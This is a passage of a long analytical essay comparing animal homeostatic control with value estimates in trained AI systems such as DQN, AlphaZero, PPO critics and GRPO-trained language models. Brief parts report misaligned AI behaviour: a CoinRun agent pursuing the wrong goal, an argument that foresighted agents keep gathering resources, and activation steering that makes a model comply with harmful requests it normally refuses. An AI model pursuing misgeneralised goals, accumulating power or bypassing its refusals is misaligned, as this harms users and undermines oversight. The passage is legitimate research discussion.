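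They propose another test in which pressing a lever brings 1 gram of food for an hour and then only an eighth of a gram. An animal whose controller only keeps it above a minimum would wait until its level fell below that minimum and then press at a new, faster rate. An animal trying to stay close to its setpoint would at first still expect a full gram, so it would wait as long as usual before pressing again. It would learn that the doses had changed only after receiving some of the smaller ones. The model predicts a brief burst of pressing at this stage, followed by a steady, faster rate. These are good tests because, unlike observing that an animal stops at the end of a meal, they distinguish wanting enough from wanting exactly the right amount.

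### Is the definition circular?

In *The Homeostatic Logic of Reward* (2018), Morville, Friston and colleagues reviewed control theory and reinforcement learning as accounts of how animals regulate their energy. They objected that such schemes rely on circular definitions, use drive functions without a principled basis, or ignore how much environments change. They favoured active inference, which is based on the free-energy theory that Friston and Ao discuss.

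It is circular to say that animals seek reward and then define reward as whatever animals seek. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge this problem in theories of conditioning, and think they avoid it by starting from the stability of the body, which people can observe. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023), which applies the model to salt appetite, also calls its definition of reward non-circular. This defence works well for body temperature, which a physiologist can measure without watching what the animal chooses. It works less well if the only evidence for a setpoint is where the animal stops eating, because the setpoint then can't explain why it stops there.

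To explain why animals eat too much rich food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, to its reward. Suppose drive is the squared distance from a setpoint of 10, each dose raises the level by 2, and the bonus is 5. At level 10, another dose is worth −4 + 5 = 1, so the animal eats it. At level 12, the next dose is worth −12 + 5 = −7, so it stops. A setpoint of 12 with no bonus would give the same result. But if the animal has only plain food, which carries no bonus, it would stop at 10 under the first explanation and at 12 under the second. The theory is testable if it uses one setpoint for several foods, but not if it uses a new one for each.

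The complaint about drive functions is harder to answer, because Keramati and Gutkin leave the exponents m and n free and choose them so that the familiar patterns appear. They suggest that evolution sets these exponents. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal that the drive should follow an animal's chance of survival at each internal state. If somebody measured those chances, researchers would no longer be free to choose the shape of the drive function.

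*Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control* (Hulme, Morville and Gutkin, 2019) is more favourable than the critical review of 2018, which Hulme and Morville had also worked on. The three researchers argue that simple constraints on the drive function can account for satiety, risk aversion and competition between needs, though they still list challenges that active inference might overcome.

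Keramati and Gutkin make a weaker argument about bodies that may have no stored setpoint. They point out that one can describe any system that settles at some level as minimising an energy function whose lowest point is that level. That is true, but it would also give a setpoint to the reservoir that settles at 1,000 litres, so it doesn't show that the animal has one.

### When the food turns bad

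Several mechanisms could make a hungry rat press a lever for food. The rat might have a stored value for pressing, learned from past rewards. It might work out the value when it sees the lever, from what pressing will bring and what its body needs. Or a simple setpoint loop might detect a shortage of food and keep the rat pressing until the shortage is gone. These mechanisms produce the same behaviour until something changes, so experimenters change either the food or the rat to tell them apart.

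In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats averse to the food they had worked for and the others averse to the free food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports that the rats earned sucrose pellets and that the experimenters caused the aversion by injecting lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food.

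If pressing depended on a stored value for pressing, both groups should press equally, because no rat had become ill from pressing. They should also press equally if pressing depended on a loop that senses only hunger, since both groups were hungry. But a rat that works out the value of pressing from the food it expects should press less if that food now disgusts it. The rats averse to the earned food did press less. A second experiment, in which the two foods alternated within each session, had the same result. Further tests confirmed that both groups' aversions were about equally strong.

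This is good evidence that the rats' pressing depended on what they expected to get. It is weaker evidence against setpoints in general, because a follower of Powers could say that the rats had a reference for eating that particular food and that illness lowered it. But the evidence rules out a loop in which any shortage of energy triggers pressing.

Rats don't always behave this way. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes how devaluation tests separate goal-directed actions from habits. After long practice, rats often keep pressing for food that they would refuse to eat. The amount of practice is not the only factor. When rats can press freely for long periods, a habit can form after about 360 rewarded presses. But in Bouton's laboratory, when rats could earn food only during a 30-second tone and some tones brought no food,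 they were still sensitive to devaluation after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. When every tone brought food, the rats formed a habit. Bouton thinks that animals pay less attention to what they are doing when the reward is certain.

A rat that presses a lever out of habit has no point at which it has had enough, at least while no food arrives to remind it that the food has lost its value. The pressing once served a goal that the rat could meet, but devaluing the food no longer affects the pressing.

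### Full rats that keep pressing

Feeding the rat tests more directly whether a goal can be met. The rat should stop pressing as soon as it is full if the pressing depends on a simple hunger loop or on a value calculated from the body's current state. It should keep pressing if the value was stored while it was hungry.

Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press for food pellets, then tested them when they were less hungry, without giving them any pellets. Being less hungry had no detectable effect on how much the rats pressed, unless they had previously eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. The rats apparently had to learn that pellets are worth less on a full stomach.

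This counts against both the hunger loop and the idea that rats always calculate value from their bodily state. It also affects how to interpret the devaluation experiment. Adams and Dickinson paired the pellets with illness several times, so the rats could taste the pellets after they had become unpleasant. When Balleine and Dickinson later used a single pairing, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test. A rat may therefore store a value for the food, separately from its knowledge that the lever produces the food, and update that value only by eating.

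The result also depends on how close the action is to the reward. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse for half of them. The rats learned the sequence for water, then had one session in which it earned sugar water. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately afterwards, which made them dislike the sugar water. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to have that effect. In a test without rewards the next day, the two groups performed the first action about equally often, but the rats that disliked the sugar water performed the second action less.

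In another experiment, Balleine and colleagues made all the rats ill and then let half of them taste the sugar again. These rats performed the first action less than the other rats did, but tasting made no difference to the second action. Satiation had produced a similar pattern in an earlier study. Full rats immediately cut back on the action closest to the food, but they reduced the earlier action only if they had eaten the food while full.

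Robert Rescorla, however, found that a single pairing of the food with illness reduced lever pressing and chain pulling, even when the rats had not tasted the food again. Balleine and colleagues point out that Rescorla's rats could reach the food without first pushing open a panel, so their levers and chains were one step closer to it. That could explain why his results differed, and it fits the results with two actions. On this account, a full rat's need is already met where the food tray is concerned, but not yet where the lever is.

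### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, created a need that their rats had never had. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid into the mouth, regardless of what the rats did. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall with its own sound, the rats received a salt solution about three times as concentrated as seawater. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing.

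The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected them with drugs that produce a severe appetite for salt. The next day the lever came out again, but no salt followed. The rats approached it on its first appearance, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pushed it down over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever.

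Later that day, the rats tasted the salt again and reacted as if they liked it. Once their sodium levels returned to normal, they were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

Rats relying on a single stored value would have stayed away until they had tasted the salt and found it good. A rat that instead computes the value afresh, from its memory that the lever means salt and its present need, can get the sign right the first time. In the example with a setpoint of 10, a dose of 2 is worth −2 when the body has enough sodium and 2 when its level has fallen to 4.

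A plain sodium loop would detect the shortage but would have no learned action for correcting it, because the rats had never corrected one. One could add an inborn attraction to anything that predicts a salty taste, but nibbling the lever still doesn't reduce the error, because nibbling had never produced the salt. The rats resemble the pigeons that kept pecking at a light after their pecks began to cancel the food. By Yin's standard, the rats' attraction to the lever isn't clearly goal-directed, though it does depend on a bodily need.

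Robinson and Berridge describe the change using the model from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). In this model, the brain adjusts a cue's learned value by a factor κ, which reflects the animal's current motivational state. For the salt lever, the model adds the logarithm of κ to the learned value. In the state the rats learned in, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value doesn't change. If the learned value is −2 and κ rises to 55, the logarithm adds about 4 and the lever is now worth about 2. κ has to depend on which need the animal has and whether the cue is relevant to it, because a general increase in motivation would also have made the sugar lever more attractive, which didn't happen.

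The rats could have done this without imagining the salt's effects. *Reward Bases*, by Millidge, Song and colleagues, proposes that animals learn a separate value for each kind of reward, such as food and water, and weight these values by their current needs. Suppose a rat has a stored forecast of 2 units of salt for the salt lever. If salt has a weight of −1 when the body has plenty, the lever is worth −2. If a shortage changes the weight to 1, the lever is immediately worth 2, with no new learning.

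The essay *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* explains why this works. For a fixed policy, the value of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their separate values. If the new weights change the policy, the old forecasts may be wrong because they depend on what the agent does, just as the value of the ledge depended on how often the agent fell. Even so, the forecasts predict how much salt or food is coming, while the weights represent what the animal needs, so the weights are the more plausible place to look for a goal.

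Robinson and Berridge note that in other experiments, rats with a new appetite for salt did not work for it until they had tasted it in that state. But in some studies, salt shortage immediately increased pressing on a lever that the rats distinctively associated with salt. Robinson and Berridge think the distinctive cue explains the different results. This would also help explain why actions close to the food respond to the body's needs sooner than earlier actions do.

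### Water that bypasses the mouth

If reward is a fall in need, it shouldn't matter how food or water gets into the body. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working and a yellow key delivered water instead, into the mouth for one group and through a tube into the stomach for the other. The first group began pecking the yellow key and then stopped as their thirst passed. The second group never took to the yellow key, although it gave them the same amount of water.

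But water in the stomach does satisfy thirst. In related tests, animals received different proportions of their water by mouth and into the stomach, and they stopped after about the same total. Water in the mouth seems to determine what the animals learn to do, and the total amount determines when they stop.

A stored value learned from the taste of water explains the choice of key, but not why the animals stopped, unless thirst also affects the value. If the value were based on the water's true effect on the body, both groups should have learned to use the yellow key. A plain thirst loop explains why the total matters, but not why one group ignored a key that would have reduced its error. Powers's theory of reorganisation also has trouble explaining this, because it holds that a change that reduces an important error should persist. Its followers could reply that water from the stomach corrects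 the error too slowly for the animal to connect the correction with the key, but a theorist who defined reward as the true fall in need could give the same reply.

Keramati and Gutkin's solution is that the animal estimates the effect of food or water from its taste, smell and feel in the mouth. This estimate, K̂, determines the reward, while the actual amount, K, determines the change in the body. Water delivered through a tube has no taste, so K̂ is 0 and the animal gets no reward. This would also explain why, as Keramati and Gutkin report, animals do not find food injected into a vein rewarding. They say food delivered straight to the stomach is also unrewarding, but only "in some cases", which suggests that taste may not be the only signal.

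The estimate can also be too high. Suppose saccharin tastes like a dose of 2 but contains no energy. An animal at level 4 gets a reward of 2 from every sip and stays at level 4. It has made no progress if its goal is to reach level 10, though it would be doing very well if its goal were reward. Keramati and Gutkin call this an overestimate, a term that makes sense only if the animal's success depends on the state of its body and not on the reward signal. The animal may have no way to tell while it drinks that its level isn't rising, though its continuing hunger is a clue.

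### Do bodily loops choose actions?

*The Mind in the Wheel*, a 14-part series on the blog Slime Mold Time Mold, argues that psychology is mostly about feedback loops. It calls these loops governors and proposes that they vote directly on what a person does. It rejects both reward functions and value functions. One of its arguments is that nothing is always rewarding, because people become sated. The first doughnut after a long day is rewarding, but by the tenth, doughnuts have become punishing.

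Byrnes replies in *Re SMTM* that the doughnut argument only refutes the idea that reward is a property of doughnuts. If reward is a signal in the brain, eating a doughnut may produce it when a person is hungry but not when they are full. Keramati and Gutkin's formula likewise gives the same dose of food a reward of 2, then 0, then −2. The argument therefore shows that a reward function has to take the state of the body into account, not that brains have no reward function.

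Byrnes thinks governors instead affect these choices through reward, and he points out that people learn many things that don't belong to any particular governor, such as how to spell. He also disputes the bloggers' idea that a slightly hungry person doesn't bother to go out for a meal because a gate blocks weak votes. He thinks the person compares going out with staying in to watch television, and slight hunger is only a small point in favour of going out.

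The results from the full rats support Byrnes on this point. If the hunger governor directly influenced lever pressing, a rat should press less as soon as it is full, but the rats had to eat the food while full before their pressing changed. The salt lever results fit direct influence better, since a new shortage changed the rats' behaviour immediately. But Byrnes's model can also explain this, because in it older brain circuits score predictions, such as a prediction of salt, according to what the body needs. A governor that directly influenced pressing would need its own way to identify which lever predicts salt.

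The bloggers and Byrnes also disagree about whether every pleasure has a point at which a need is met. The bloggers explain happiness as the correction of an error. Byrnes accepts this for relief from a full bladder, but thinks the explanation becomes nearly empty if a beautiful view has to correct a shortage of beautiful views. To give that claim content, somebody would have to find a point at which people have seen enough beautiful views, and show that seeing more is unpleasant. Without such evidence, it is more natural to say that some things people want have setpoints and others don't.

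### Having enough and making sure of it

*Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* argues that animals can satisfy most of their bodily aims, since they need enough food, for example, rather than as much as possible. The essay suggests giving AI systems similar aims. An agent that can easily get enough of what it wants has less reason to gather power and resources than one that always wants more, especially if a wide range of outcomes would satisfy it.

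This seems right for an agent that stops when it has enough, but a learner that looks ahead may not stop. Suppose an animal is at its setpoint of 10 today but has a 1 per cent chance of being 6 short next winter. If drive is simply the distance from the setpoint, that risk adds 0.06 to the animal's expected future drive. Storing more food might cut the chance to 0.1 per cent and the added drive to 0.006, and a bigger store could reduce both further. If storing food has no drawbacks, the animal always has a reason to store more, even though its setpoint stays at 10.

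A plain loop with the same setpoint does nothing at level 10, because its error is zero, and it will be no better prepared when winter comes. The animal that stores food can meet its goal on any given day, but it can nearly always do more to make sure of meeting it later.

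## Whether the evaluation steers action after training

To test whether a value estimate affects what a trained AI system does, an engineer can change the estimate after training, leave everything else alone, and see whether the system acts differently. A thermostat's setpoint passes this test, since turning the dial from 20 to 22 makes the heater produce more heat. The value estimates of some trained systems pass it too, but in others an engineer could delete the estimates without affecting anything the system does.

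### Picking the highest action value

The deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned Breakout from the screen image, uses its estimates most directly. As the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) describes in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the network estimates how many points will follow each action a human player could take with the joystick, and the program takes the action with the highest estimate.

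If the estimated action values in some frame are 3.1 for moving left, 3.4 for staying put and 3.0 for moving right, the paddle stays put. Raising the value for moving right to 3.5 sends it right. Raising all three values by 10 doesn't change the paddle's movement, although it makes them inaccurate as forecasts. After training, the program still needs the action values to choose a move, but it doesn't need to see any reward.

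This design also works for harder games. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes QZero, a Go program with a single network of action values. The paper reports that after five months of training on seven graphics processors, QZero played about as well as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading professionals.

### Discarding the critic

In a typical actor–critic system, the critic affects the actor only during training. Engineers then discard the critic or leave it disconnected, so editing its estimates doesn't change what the actor does. The actor might still have learned to pursue states that the critic estimates to be valuable, but an experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggests that it need not.

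The CoinRun agent's critic gave high value estimates at the end of the level with or without the coin. In a further test, the agent could walk through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that sought high estimates would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The actor seemed to have learned to move right and the critic to assign high value to reaching the wall, although the reward was for getting the coin.

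In training, these three things always occurred together, and the actor couldn't pass through the solid wall, so the critic never corrected it for doing so. The experiment therefore shows that the actor's behavior can diverge from the critic's evaluation in unfamiliar surroundings, but not that the critic had no influence on what the actor learned. Langosco and colleagues add that this divergence could happen even if the critic had learned the true value function.

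The paper also proposes a method for attributing a goal to a policy without looking at a critic. The method compares two explanations of a run, one in which the policy is trying to earn some reward and one in which it follows an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that went to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, but only 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. If this method is sound, a system can pursue a goal, even the wrong one, with no evaluator running.

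### Scoring imagined positions

DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero keep their evaluators after training. AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a single value, which estimates the game's result from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Before moving, the program simulates many continuations. Each simulation follows a line of play to a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network scores that position, and the search averages the score into its record of the moves that led there.

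At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest total, which *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) writes in essentially this form:

Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found so far after the move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of visits to the move, and C is a constant. The second term directs the search towards moves with a high probability and few visits. In match play, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits when the search ends.

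Take a position with two moves, 100 visits and C equal to 1. Move A has a value of 0.3, a probability of 0.6 and 78 visits. Move B has a value of 0.2, a probability of 0.4 and 22 visits. Their totals are

A: 0.3 + 0.6 × 10 / 79 = 0.376

B: 0.2 + 0.4 × 10 / 23 = 0.374

The next simulation therefore follows A. If B's value were 0.4 instead of 0.2, its total would be 0.574 and the simulation would follow B.

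A single simulation doesn't decide the move, but the effect accumulates over many. Suppose, for simplicity, that every position that follows a given move has the same value. If B's value is 0.2, A gets about 78 of the first 100 visits and the program plays A. If B's value is 0.4 from the start, B gets about 64 and the program plays B. The rules, the search and the network's move probabilities are the same in both cases.

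A long enough search can override the policy. Suppose the values are 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, as before, but the network gives B a probability of 0.9 and A only 0.1. B would get about 68 per cent of the first 100 visits, but A would get about 91 per cent of the first 10,000, because the second term shrinks as the visits add up. In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program of the time, AlphaZero had a minute per move and examined about 80,000 positions per second. Stockfish examined 70 million per second and won none of the games.

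*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that the search improves play only if the value estimates are accurate enough. If somebody altered the network to give 0.9 to every position with a knight in the corner, AlphaZero would start moving its knights into corners. But the rules, not the network, score finished games, so if a simulation reached a forced checkmate, the program would choose that, at 1, over a cornered knight. It would still be playing to win, but with inaccurate value estimates, whereas turning a thermostat up to 22 changes its setpoint without introducing an error.

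If we kept the network but reversed the scores for finished games, so that being checkmated counted as 1, the program would play well for most of the game and then play to lose once its search could reach the end. The learned values would steer nearly every move, but the scores for finished games would better indicate the program's aim, as in the tic-tac-toe program's table. In self-play, one network also rates positions for whichever player is to move, so the same values help both White and Black try to win.

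### Language models with and without a critic

For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and an action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The reward usually comes only when the answer is complete, so PPO trains a critic to forecast it after each token. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *TPPO* that PPO is still widely used to train models to reason, but that its critics often fail to track how the chance of success changes during an answer. A critic designed to track those changes raised mathematics scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points on two models. It did so by improving what the policy learned, and its estimates did not steer the models after training.

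Other methods drop the critic because, as *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains, it can be slow, inaccurate and use a lot of memory. The best known is GRPO, which has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and each of the others scores −0.58. Training then makes every token in the correct answer more likely and every token in the others less likely.

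The 0.25 is a rough estimate of the prompt's value under the current policy, but GRPO uses it once and then discards it. A model trained this way has no separate evaluator for an engineer to edit.

### Putting a discarded critic to work

*Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) uses the critics that researchers normally discard after training language models with PPO. Before each token is chosen, a search runs with nearly the same selection rule as AlphaZero's. The policy proposes likely tokens, the critic scores the partial texts they lead to, and the tokens that the search visited most are favoured. In one example, the model had to give a hopeful ending to "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ...". The policy alone ranked "bad" first and continued gloomily. After the search, "person" ranked first and the text turned positive.

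The search raised the share of continuations with the desired tone from 52 to 87 per cent when that tone was positive, and from 65 to 91 per cent when it was negative. A measure of the most toxic text produced fell by about a third. The gains were much smaller on other tasks. When the model wrote background facts to help another model answer questions, the other model's accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, and human judges preferred the chatbot's answers only slightly more often when it used the search.

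However, people judged the search's continuations less relevant to the prompt than those of the policy alone, especially when the desired tone was negative. Without shortcuts, the search would also make generation about 100 times slower. Still, it steered tone better than sampling many finished texts and letting the critic pick one, which left the share of positive continuations at 51 per cent.

The same critic was used in both cases, but its estimates could not affect the text in the ordinary arrangement and made a large difference to it in the search. Whether a value estimate steers action therefore depends on how the rest of the system uses it. If steering action were enough to make a state a goal, the critic's estimate would have become a goal when Liu and colleagues connected the critic to the search. But the policy was already producing positive text more often than not, and the search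 made it better at this, so it seems more natural to say that the system gained a new means to a goal it already had.

A comparison of the critic, which forecasts success, with the reward model, which defines it, supports this reading. Liu and colleagues found that the chatbot's average reward was 1.75 when the critic guided the search, 1.72 with no search, and 1.70 when the reward model replaced the critic. These differences are small, but the reward model also did worse than the critic at steering the tone of a text.

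The critic forecasts what would happen if the old policy finished the text unaided, although the search now helps to finish it. The forecast can still be useful. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that always taking the action with the highest value under an old policy does at least as well as that policy from every state. If the old policy solves a task half the time, and one available action would raise that to 60 per cent, taking that action helps even if the old policy chooses every later one.

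Their own system selects actions without a trained critic. At each step of a computing task, one language model proposes four or eight actions, a second model picks the one most likely to make real progress, and only that one runs. This improved accuracy by 5 to 10 per cent, and the agents repeated failed commands less. The selecting models were better at the tasks than the proposing models, which may explain part of the gain. The selector compares the candidates directly and doesn't need to forecast a return. The task description, which both models read, specifies what counts as progress, so it is a better candidate for the goal than the selector's preference for one command over another.

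*ReST-RL* (2025) describes a code-writing system in which one value model both guides the search and chooses the final program. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) reports that a growing body of work guides language models with learned value functions. Because the value estimates are often imperfect, the paper analyses a method that can backtrack.

Sareen and colleagues added an evaluator back to models trained by methods like GRPO. During training, the same model also learns to judge whether a solution is correct, and its probability of answering "Yes" becomes the solution's score. At run time, the model writes many solutions, adds up the scores for each answer and gives the answer with the highest total. If three solutions reach 12 with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two reach 15 with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, then 12 wins a simple vote but 15 wins the weighted vote by 1.7 to 0.7.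 This method raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by more than 20 per cent compared with the same training without the evaluator. Here the evaluation affects which answer the system gives, but not how it writes the solutions.

### Motivation, evaluation and reasons

In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin compares DQN with AlphaGo to ask which AI systems could have experiences that feel good or bad. He proposes that such an experience is a conscious state that picks out something present or imagined and motivates an action that amounts to a judgement on it. For example, feeling a stone in one's shoe motivates a person to avoid that state. More tentatively, he adds that the experience should feed into further thinking instead of causing an action directly.

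AlphaGo's value network seems to meet these conditions, leaving aside consciousness. It evaluates possible future positions during play, with no reward signal and no learning, and its evaluations change how likely the program is to play towards those positions. Butlin thinks DQN's action values are more like feelings of motivation, because they are the final result of evaluating actions and not an input to further thinking.

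Only part of this applies to goals. A goal need not be conscious or feed into much further thinking. A setpoint, for example, affects the heater through little more than a subtraction. But the distinction between evaluating an outcome and being ready to act is useful. In a feedback loop, DQN's outputs would correspond more closely to the command sent to the heater than to the setpoint. AlphaGo's scores come closer to specifying an aim because they apply to positions the program could bring about. Still, having a score doesn't make a position a goal, since the search also scores thousands of positions that the program then avoids.

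In an earlier paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argued that reinforcement learners that use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons. AlphaZero fits this description, since it can choose a move because of the position it leads to. DQN may choose an equally good action, but its action value doesn't record what the action leads to. If searching ahead is what makes a score part of a reason, the score can't be part of a reason without the rest of the search.

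Butlin, however, thinks a system can have a goal without searching ahead. Reinforcement learning favours actions for what they make possible later, and in his view this history gives the system a goal. An image classifier also learns, but its label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, so it can't learn to use one output as a means to something later. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, Fred Dretske's view that a thermostat isn't an agent because its responses don't come from learning. On this account, DQN has a goal and the thermostat doesn't, whereas a follower of Powers would say the reverse. A policy whose critic has been deleted would also still have a goal on this account, because the deletion doesn't change how the policy came to act as it does.

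*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) similarly argues that an agent can have intentions without planning, but it can be hard to tell whether an agent plans. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, by a model-free method. The network had no built-in search procedure, but it stored future moves in its internal activity. It extended plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it could erase the last few steps of a plan so that another could form. A policy may therefore still look ahead after its critic is discarded.

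### Reading a value signal and changing it

A policy might also contain value estimates. Researchers look for them with probes, small models that learn to predict something from another network's internal activity. But a successful probe shows only that the information is there, not that the policy uses it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) therefore recommends intervention, altering the information in a state and checking whether the related behaviour changes. It also points out that a realistic sculpture can represent something in a gallery and serve as a paperweight elsewhere. Similarly, the critic that guided text generation had a role in one arrangement but not in another.

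In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model began its answer, whether the answer would be correct. The probes could predict this from less than 1 per cent of the units in a layer, which the researchers call value neurons. When they set the top 1 per cent of units to zero in one layer at a time, the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75 per cent to an average of 20 per cent across the four layers tested. Zeroing the same number of random units barely affected accuracy. Zeroing value neurons also hurt performance on other reasoning tests, but had little effect on tests of factual recall.

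This shows that the model needs those units for reasoning, but not that it uses them to evaluate anything. Xu and colleagues call the causal evidence preliminary and note that the chosen units may overlap with ones that have unusually large activity, whose removal could do damage for other reasons. Redirecting a system is also better evidence of a setpoint than disabling it. Removing a thermostat's fuse stops the heating even though the fuse isn't the setpoint, while turning the dial leaves the system working toward a different temperature.

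Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, repeatedly offered two language models a choice between two tasks and calculated from the choices how strongly each model preferred each task. They then trained a probe to predict those preferences, which gave them a direction in the model's internal activity. In one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, they pushed the activity for one task along this direction and the activity for the other task the opposite way. Depending on which way they pushed, the chance that the model chose a given task ranged from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. A push of the same size in a random direction had no effect.

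The researchers chose the range of strengths to report after seeing the results, but the effect is too large for that to explain it. This is good evidence that the signal affects choice. Pushing on the signal redirected the model instead of disabling it, and the same push could also make the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

Gilg and colleagues fitted the signal to the model's choices, though, not to the rewards that followed, so it isn't a value function in the reinforcement-learning sense. In the talk on valenced experience, Butlin, who worked on the study, suggests that the signal comes more from the model's ability to play characters than from reinforcement learning. Harmless tasks scored higher on the probe than harmful ones when the model played its usual assistant, but the order reversed when a prompt told it to play an evil character. Pushing along the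 same direction still controlled the evil character's choices, and on open-ended questions it could make the character more evil. The direction seems to represent whatever the current character favours, so an observer who could read only its strength would know how much the model favoured a task, but not what the character wanted.
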